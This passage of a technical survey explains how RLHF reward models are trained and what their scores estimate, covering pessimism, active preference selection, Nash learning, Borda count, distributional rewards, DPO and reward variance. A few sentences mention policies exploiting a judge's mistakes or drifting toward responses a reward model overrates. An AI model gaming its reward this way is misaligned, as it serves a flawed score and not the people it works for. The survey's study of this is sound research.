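Minimizing regret makes sense when users make the comparisons, because they suffer from bad results, but paid annotators don't mind reading a bad response. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) calls this second case *pure exploration*, in which every comparison counts the same and only the final answer matters.

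### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

Developers often can't collect more comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) showed that a pessimistic estimate of the reward can prevent the failure described earlier, in which one chance result gives a bad response the highest score.

The proof uses four responses. For example, suppose a response may contain jargon, which lowers its true reward by 1, and an example, which raises it by 0.1. The dataset has 10,000 comparisons between jargon with an example and jargon alone, but only one between jargon alone and a response with neither. The jargon response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood fit gives jargon the highest weight allowed, say 2.

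A pessimistic estimate scores each response at the low end of its plausible range. In the table, the lower bound is two standard errors below the fitted reward, and the response with neither feature counts as zero.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon and an example | −0.9 | 2.1 | −1.9 or less |
| Jargon only | −1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 or less |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
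| An example only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The fitted model predicts the 10,001 comparisons about as well as any model could. But a greedy policy, which always picks the highest-scoring response, chooses jargon with an example, which is one point worse than the best response. Ten times as many comparisons of the first kind wouldn't help. The pessimistic policy picks the best response, because the value of an example is estimated precisely from 10,000 comparisons, while the weight on jargon has a standard error of at least 2.

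Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected shortfall in such a case stays above 0.1 however large the dataset is, while the pessimistic policy's shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The pessimistic policy's result requires *coverage*, meaning that the data must accurately determine the value of the best response relative to the response that counts as zero. The choice of zero point can change which response the pessimistic policy picks. If jargon alone counts as zero, the lower bound for jargon with an example is 0.06, both jargon-free responses look very risky, and the pessimistic policy makes the same mistake as the greedy one. The paper's rule of thumb is to use the most common features in the data as the zero point, which in this example would be jargon alone.

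Computing these bounds for a large neural network is impractical. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy close to the kind of text the comparisons cover.

### Which comparisons to ask for

When developers can still collect labels, they should request them where the reward model is uncertain. In the jargon example, that means more comparisons between responses with jargon and responses with neither feature. Liu, Shi and Sun treat this as a problem of experimental design, in which the developer chooses both the comparison and the annotator to learn the most about the reward model.

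For a reward that depends on a single feature, the information in one comparison is

$$p(1-p)\,(h_A - h_B)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that A wins and $h$ is the feature. The first factor is largest for a tie. The second is zero if the responses have the same feature value. When the true weight is 1, the product peaks for a pair that people would split about 92–8. A close pair is therefore worth asking about if the responses differ in ways that happen to balance out, but not if they are nearly the same.

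Recent papers differ on which pairs of responses to choose for labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic strategies, which favour responses that might turn out to be very good, can explore inefficiently. Its proposed method instead targets uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

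The broadest experiment suggests large gaps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, used a group of small networks to predict each answer's reward and how uncertain that reward was, and selected one pair of answers per prompt for labelling. They then used the labelled pairs to fine-tune a policy with direct preference optimization and, separately, to train a Bradley-Terry reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on *RewardBench 2* for the reward model.

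| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely winners (a duelling-bandit rule) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The duelling-bandit rule did worse than random choice. It kept regret low by finding good responses, as designed, but two good responses differ too little to teach the policy much. With the two rules that look for a likely gap in quality between responses, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better policies than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset. A language model supplied all the labels by scoring each response, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules work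 when human labellers disagree.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a larger reduction in the number of choices needed for training. They updated a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 64 choices, and used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy matched one trained in the standard way on 200,000. The often-quoted thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation to a million choices. A larger reward model both simulated the choices and graded the final policies, so the result still needs to be tested with people.

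Their system relies heavily on the reward model. For each batch of 64 labelled pairs, the model supplies the training signal for 512 ordered pairs, half of them for prompts without any labels. The team also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, which beat the standard method but wasn't competitive with the version with a reward model.

### One response, one action

Nearly all of this work, including Lee and colleagues' theory of pointwise and pairwise losses, treats a whole response as a single action that does not affect the next prompt. Cai shows that treating each token as a separate action gives the same policy gradient, as long as the reward depends only on the finished response.

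The assumption fits a dataset of unrelated prompts, but it fits a conversation less well because a reply affects what the user asks next. A clarifying question might lose a comparison with an immediate answer and still lead to a better result two turns later. People could reward the question for that result only if they compared whole conversations.

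## What the score should stand for

The losses described so far determine which quantity a reward model estimates, but not whether a policy should maximise it. Researchers have proposed several quantities the score could represent: how much people value a response, how often it would beat other responses, a summary of the views of people who disagree, its effect on the rest of a conversation, and how much more likely it is under one policy than another.

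### A latent utility

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a fixed quality, which can be read as a *utility*, a number for how much people value the response. This gives the policy a definite quantity to maximise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews statistical work according to which enough comparisons recover the true utility differences if choices follow the model.

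A group has such a utility only if its preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that transitivity is also sufficient, under a definition that makes no assumption about how scores turn into probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model requires more than transitivity because it also fixes how strong the preference for A over C must be.

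Three raters are enough to break transitivity:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would need $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so its log loss is 0.69. A pairwise judge can predict the actual 67%, which lowers the loss to 0.64.

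Every rater in this example is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that one person's choices can also be cyclic when different qualities decide different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built artificial cycles of this kind from a dataset that rates responses on four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. In one version, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, so a scalar score can get at most five of the six pairs right. Pairwise models first reached 75% accuracy by learning that the fourth response wins, then approached 100% as they learned the cycle.

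It is less clear how often cycles matter in real data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats them mostly as a labelling problem. It uses the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation, and corrects or down-weights cyclic labels that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgements. That is reasonable when a cycle comes from careless labels or near-ties, but with the three raters above it would discard sincere votes.

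### The chance of winning

A *pairwise preference model* reads two responses and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. A judge that names the better response without writing a trace is one example, if developers train it with a log loss. To get a score for a single response, developers can average over opponents $y'$ drawn from some policy $\pi'$:

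$$P(y \succ \pi' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi'}\left[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right]$$

This quantity exists whether or not people's preferences are transitive, and developers can check it by asking people to compare responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives another argument for it. A scalar reward model implicitly compares each response with the others in its training data, so its scores change when that data comes from a different policy. A pairwise model reads both responses, so with enough data its estimate doesn't depend on which policy produced them.

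Maximising the average score and maximising the chance of winning can lead to different policies even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1, while another's score 0 in 80% of cases and 6 in the other 20%. The second policy has the higher average score, 1.2, but people would prefer the first policy's response in 59% of comparisons. This is because once a response is clearly better than its rival, a higher score only slightly raises its chance of winning.

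The difficulty with a win probability is choosing the opponent. For example, people might prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60%, and C to A 60%.

| Opponent | A wins (%) | B wins (%) | C wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 50 |

When preferences among three responses form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, each opponent makes a different response look best. A knockout tournament doesn't solve the problem, because whichever response sits out the first round will win the second.

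#### A fixed opponent

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compares each of the policy's responses with a reference answer, the *anchor*, which is fixed in advance for each prompt. The reward is the probability that the response beats the anchor, as estimated by a pairwise judge trained on about 262,000 human-labelled pairs. The judge scores the two responses in both orders and the results are averaged, so a response identical to the anchor always gets exactly 0.5.

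A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward flattens out as the policy improves. If the log-odds of beating the anchor rise by a small amount, the reward rises by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. The factor is 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched and 0.05 when the policy's response wins 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues see this as protection, because the policy gains little from raising an already high score on prompts where it might be exploiting the judge's mistakes. But with a weak anchor, the policy would stop learning soon after training began.

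The anchor also makes it harder to predict a baseline for PPO. The value network can't predict the reward accurately without the anchor as input, but with it, the predictions depend on information that the policy lacks when writing the response. Xu and colleagues tried both. For the version without the anchor, they trained the value network on scores from a scalar model that imitated the pairwise judge.

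#### An opponent that adapts

*Nash learning from human feedback*, the method of Munos and colleagues, looks for a policy that does well against every opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In the example above, the solution is to give A and B 25% of the time each and C 50% of the time. Against this mixture, A wins $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$ of its comparisons. B and C also win half of theirs, so no policy can beat the mixture more than half the time.

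A Bradley-Terry model fitted equally to all three pairs would rank A first, because A wins 55% of its comparisons with the other two responses, while C wins 50% and B 45%. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on those scores would always give A, although 60% of people prefer C to A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy that always gives the same response can't reflect this lack of consensus. Munos and colleagues point out that such a policy can also be unstable. In their example with three groups of raters, a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches the policy from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash policy's probabilities barely change.

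If one response beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always gives that response, and it mixes responses only when there is no such winner. It would give A every time for the pair that raters split 70–30, so it doesn't represent minorities in general.

To train such a policy, Munos and colleagues sample one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, then reward the first with its probability of winning minus one half, and apply the usual KL penalty. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. On a summarisation task judged by a large language model, the policy trained against the best blend beat an ordinary RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons. Training against the current policy alone gave 49%, and training against the fixed starting policy gave 15%. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two methods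 used different models of people's preferences. Comparing the opponents is more informative, since those policies shared a preference model, and the results suggest that a fixed opponent is a poor choice. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) has since applied the same objective to diffusion models, which mostly generate images.

### A summary of people who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B:

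| Share of raters | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 2.0 |

If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.41 higher than B. A regression model trained on the utilities themselves would instead score B 1.4 higher.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a company that uses customer feedback to train a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot stop mentioning the grants, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

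Average utility isn't always the better target. It gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. It also requires measuring everyone's utility on a common scale, and there is no obvious way to check that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

#### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons can't always reveal average utility, however many there are. If the 40% valued B at 0.5 instead of 5, they would still choose B every time, and the dataset would look the same. But B's average utility would be 0.2, below A's 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

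Noisy choices give a little more information about how strong preferences are. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. If the 60% who prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B choose it 99% of the time, the minority's stronger preferences reverse the result, and A wins just 44% of comparisons. Choices barely distinguish between very strong preferences, though, because a rater who values B at 50 behaves almost exactly like one who values it at 5.

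Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey how bad the outcome can be when each rater makes one comparison. They measure this as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a policy delivers, in the worst case consistent with the data. This ratio grows as raters choose more decisively, because decisive choices carry less information about how strong the raters' preferences are. For very decisive raters, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as large under Bradley-Terry scores as under Nash learning, which achieves the best possible guarantee.

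More information from each rater helps. According to the survey, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is, under some structural assumptions. Developers could then choose how to combine the types' utilities. For example, they might prefer a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest, even though both average 2. How long a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strong a preference is.

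#### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with more than two responses, the pairwise loss ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule, rather than simply following the majority. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response from the set.

The proof is short. Suppose raters compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each response any score. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score $r_y$ is zero, which gives

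$$\sum_{z} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

where the sums run over the other responses. The right-hand side is the response's actual number of wins, on average, and the left-hand side is the number that the model predicts. The predicted number rises with the score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The argument doesn't assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

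Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the other two (%) | Borda count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 against B, 60 against C | 60 |
| B | 40 against A, 100 against C | 70 |
| C | 40 against A, 0 against B | 20 |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the others, but the Bradley-Terry model scores B highest because no rater ranks it last. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and report the usual criticism that it can favour bland ones.

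The result also changes if developers collect several votes per pair and keep only the majority's choice as the label, which Halpern and colleagues say is common. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, and A comes first because it beats two.

Raters can exploit Borda count. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. Raters who expect their labels to shape a chatbot therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

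Adding paraphrases of a response can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change. In the earlier cycle, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If the dataset gains two paraphrases of C, A is compared with three versions of the response it tends to lose to, and its Borda count falls from 55% to 47.5%. B's rises from 45% to 52.5%, so B now ranks first. This could easily happen in practice, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe is to give less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide how to measure closeness.

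Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. The Borda result therefore holds only approximately for them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with fixed features and a linear head can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second.

#### A distribution instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution of utilities for each response, which they call *distributional preference learning*. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If raters prefer A to B, the loss is

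$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Another version outputs a probability for each of several utility levels, much like the ordinal reward model described earlier.

They tested the method on a dataset where raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't indicate which standard applied to which pair. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

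| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Scoring each response by the mean of its distribution gave no improvement. The gain came from using the 1st percentile, which is low if the response does badly by either standard. The distributions also showed that the two standards conflicted. The text explained 63% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but 41% for the two combined.

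Like the ordinal model, the method can flag disagreement but can't recover the strength of preferences from comparisons alone. A cautious score also wouldn't separate the responses in the example at the start of this subsection. Each response has a utility of 0 for at least 40% of raters, so the 1st percentiles would tie even with the true utilities.

### Reward over time, or advantage

Raters may or may not consider how a response affects the rest of a conversation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) compares two assumptions about how people judge a stretch of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they prefer the stretch with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during it. The other is that they prefer the stretch with less *regret*, the amount of achievable reward lost through that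 behaviour.

Suppose a robot loses one point for each step it takes to reach a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in a second clip it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a rater who judged by partial return would be indifferent. But the second clip leaves the robot four steps further from the goal than the first does, so its regret is 4 and the first clip's is 0. Most people would choose the first clip. In an earlier study by members of the same group, regret fitted people's recorded preferences better than partial return did.

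For a single action $a$ in a situation $s$, regret is the negative of the *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward from acting as well as possible, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total from taking action $a$ first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. Policy gradients use a different advantage, which compares an output with the policy's average output rather than the best one.

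#### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, the standard loss fits the optimal advantage, but developers use the result as a reward. Knox and colleagues find that this mistake does surprisingly little harm. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in any situation and negative for worse ones, so no sequence of actions can total more than 0, and the policies that reach 0 are the same ones that are optimal under the true reward. Learning is also faster, because each score already reflects the long-term consequences. But reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, since choosing the action with the highest score at each step is optimal.

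A learned approximation causes problems when its best score in each situation isn't exactly 0, which can happen because comparisons between stretches of equal length don't determine the overall level of the scores. If the scores are all 0.1 too high, an agent that sums them can walk in circles and collect 0.1 per step forever. If they are all 0.1 too low, the agent has a reason to finish early, even if it finishes badly.

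Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. Whether the agent could raise its total score by going in circles predicted well whether summing the scores would do better or worse than picking the action with the highest score at each step. Adding clips that continued past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, moved the highest scores closer to 0 and greatly improved the policies that treated the scores as rewards.

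#### One response as one action

Treating a chat response as a single action is hard to justify if its score is a reward for the current turn alone. For example, the clarifying question mentioned earlier might be worth 0 now but lead to an answer worth 1, while an immediate guess is worth 0.6 on average and ends the conversation.

| Response | Reward for this turn | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
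| Immediate guess | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 |

A policy that maximises the reward for each turn will guess, whereas one that maximises the optimal advantage for each turn will ask the question. Knox and colleagues therefore argue that standard RLHF makes more sense if its scores estimate the optimal advantage. Treating a response as a single action then loses nothing, because the score already includes the value of what follows.

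This depends on raters anticipating where each response leads. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a simple simulated task, and raters who see only the next message may well prefer the immediate guess. If they do, training on single responses will teach the policy to guess too early. The distinction doesn't matter for two complete answers that both end the conversation, because the return and the optimal advantage then differ only by $V^*$, which is the same for both answers and cancels in the comparison.

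### The log-ratio of two policies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model, because any policy already defines a reward. As noted earlier, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a sum $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

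$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. Putting the difference into the pairwise loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

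The *implicit reward* $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how much more likely the response has become since the start of training. For the pair that raters split 70–30, the best gap in implicit reward is 0.85, the same as for a scalar model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios must differ by 8.5, so training has to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 4,800.

#### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

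An implicit reward model usually ranks new responses less accurately than a scalar one, even when both share the same base model, data and loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) attributes the difference to the implicit model's greater reliance on individual words. A scalar model scores the hidden state at the end of a response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so raising the score of one tends to raise the scores of the others. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. If training makes "Yes" more likely, the other words that could appear in its place must together become less likely, and these include words with a similar meaning, such as "Sure".

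To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of model on prompts that ask whether the assistant agrees with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the scalar models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had lowered the implicit reward of responses that meant the same as the preferred ones.

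The differences were smaller on realistic data, and one reversed. The table shows average results for six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat data.

| Test data | Scalar (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Dependence on exact wording explains the first two rows, but it doesn't explain why the implicit models did better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

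They also reject the popular explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The implicit reward depends only on the change in a response's probability, and a correct answer can become a hundred times as likely but still be far too rare for the policy to produce. In one experiment, the models had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model identified 99.3% of the correct routes in unseen pairs, slightly more than the scalar model's 98.0%, but produced no correct routes itself.

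### Whether a separate reward model can help

One argument for skipping the reward model is that everything it learns about people's preferences comes from the labels, so passing the labels through it can lose information but can't add any. Sampling new responses from the policy adds none either, since no person judges them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* strengthens this argument by proving that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

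In practice, the reward model still helps. The same paper compared DPO on the original preference pairs with an *online* version, in which the policy generates 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. Both versions used the same human labels, starting model and settings. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones.

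| Training | 1.4 billion parameters (%) | 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Longer training doesn't explain the gap, since a second pass over the original pairs brought the smaller model only to 52.2%.

The paper's explanation is that recognising a good response is often simpler than writing one. A few thousand labels may be enough to learn a simple rule for what makes a good summary, but not enough to determine the best probability for every possible summary. Once the reward model has learned the rule, reinforcement learning uses computation instead of labels to find the best policy under that rule. This restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all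 the policies that the network can represent, many of which fit the labels equally well. Information theory limits how much information the labels contain, but a learner with limited data may not extract all of it.

"Simple" here has to mean that the rule is easy to learn from examples. It can't mean small, because reward models are often as large as the policies they train. The experiments cover small models and one task, and the paper reached its explanation partly by finding evidence against others, such as better regularisation. The explanation is compatible with the result on finding routes, because Razin and colleagues were explaining how accurately reward models rank responses, not how well the resulting policies write them. They suggest that dependence on exact wording could be another reason DPO policies do worse.

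Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, put numbers on the argument for a simplified case, where the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and the policy's log-probabilities depend on $d_P$ features. With $n$ preference pairs and ignoring the effect of the KL penalty, the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \quad \text{for RLHF}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \quad \text{for DPO}$$

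With $\beta$ set to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the DPO term becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO's shortfall is roughly ten times as large.

The advantage disappears if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. In that case RLHF has an extra error that more data cannot remove, while adjusting $\beta$ can limit DPO's extra error. A separate reward model therefore helps when people's preferences follow a rule that is easier to learn than the policy and that the reward model can represent.

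### What each objective estimates

Each training objective estimates all or part of one of these quantities. Whether the score estimates return or advantage depends on whether the raters considered what would happen after the response, not on the objective.

| Training objective | What the output estimates |
|---|---|
| Pairwise log loss, scalar model | Latent utility if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise a ranking by Borda count |
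| Pairwise log loss on majority-vote labels | A ranking by the number of majority contests won |
| Squared error on ratings | Average utility, if all raters use the scale in the same way |
| Cross-entropy on correctness labels | The log-odds of being correct, whatever people prefer |
| Next-token loss, pairwise judge with no trace | The chance of beating one particular opponent |
| 0/1 reward, pairwise judge | The majority's choice in each pair |
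| Comparison-to-average reward, pointwise judge | An order of responses, with no fixed scale |
| Distributional loss | The spread of utilities across raters, as far as comparisons reveal it |
| Direct preference optimization | The same quantity as the pairwise log loss, expressed as a log-ratio of policies |

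## Which objective gives the better training signal

Developers can test a reward model by counting how often it agrees with recorded labels on a fixed set of preference pairs, as RewardBench does, or by training a policy with it and measuring how good the policy becomes. The first test takes much less compute, so most comparisons of training objectives rely on it, including those in the J1 and RM-R1 papers.

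Benchmarks and policy training can rank the same reward models differently. A benchmark often pairs responses from different language models, whereas in policy training the reward model scores several responses from one policy, and these tend to be similar. Training also pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so a mistake that affects one benchmark pair in a thousand can end up affecting most of the policy's responses.

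### Accurate scores and slow learning

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy badly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own responses are:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

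A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, not the gaps between them, so an accurate model can still have low reward variance. If it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, every advantage is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to give three responses, and two reward models score them as follows.

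| Response | True reward | Compressed scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The compressed scores rank all three pairs correctly. The spread-out scores get B and C the wrong way round, so their accuracy is 67%. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per response, the basic policy gradient initially raises the expected true reward at a rate of

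$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \left(r(y) - \bar r\right)\left(\hat r(y) - \bar{\hat r}\right)$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ the reward model's score, and the bars mark averages. The rate is 0.0011 with the compressed scores and 0.044 with the spread-out ones, so the less accurate model improves the policy 40 times as fast.

Multiplying the compressed scores by 50 would solve the problem here, so variances are comparable only between reward models with the same overall scale. The difficulty arises when a reward model uses most of its range on responses that the policy rarely writes, such as gibberish, and has little left to separate the likely ones.

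Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, while some almost entirely inaccurate one makes it fast. This second proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. They further show that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another, because the two policies produce different responses. None of this applies to best-of-*n* sampling, which only needs the reward model to rank responses correctly.

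GRPO gives a different result because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, the accurate model's compressed scores give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the other model's spread-out scores give 1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. The accurate model now improves the policy about a third faster than the other model. But when scores are nearly identical, the division also magnifies any random error in them.

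The main experiments used a policy-gradient method without this division. An existing reward model supplied the "true" reward, and the researchers trained five Bradley-Terry models on its labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward without changing the order of its values. The table shows three of the trained models, the compressed one and the true reward.

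| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner than the policy trained on the true reward, and some could get worse. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed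 model, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, but this result is based on only a handful of reward models.

High reward variance does not help if the reward model is too inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but the model was too inaccurate for this gain to carry over to the true reward.

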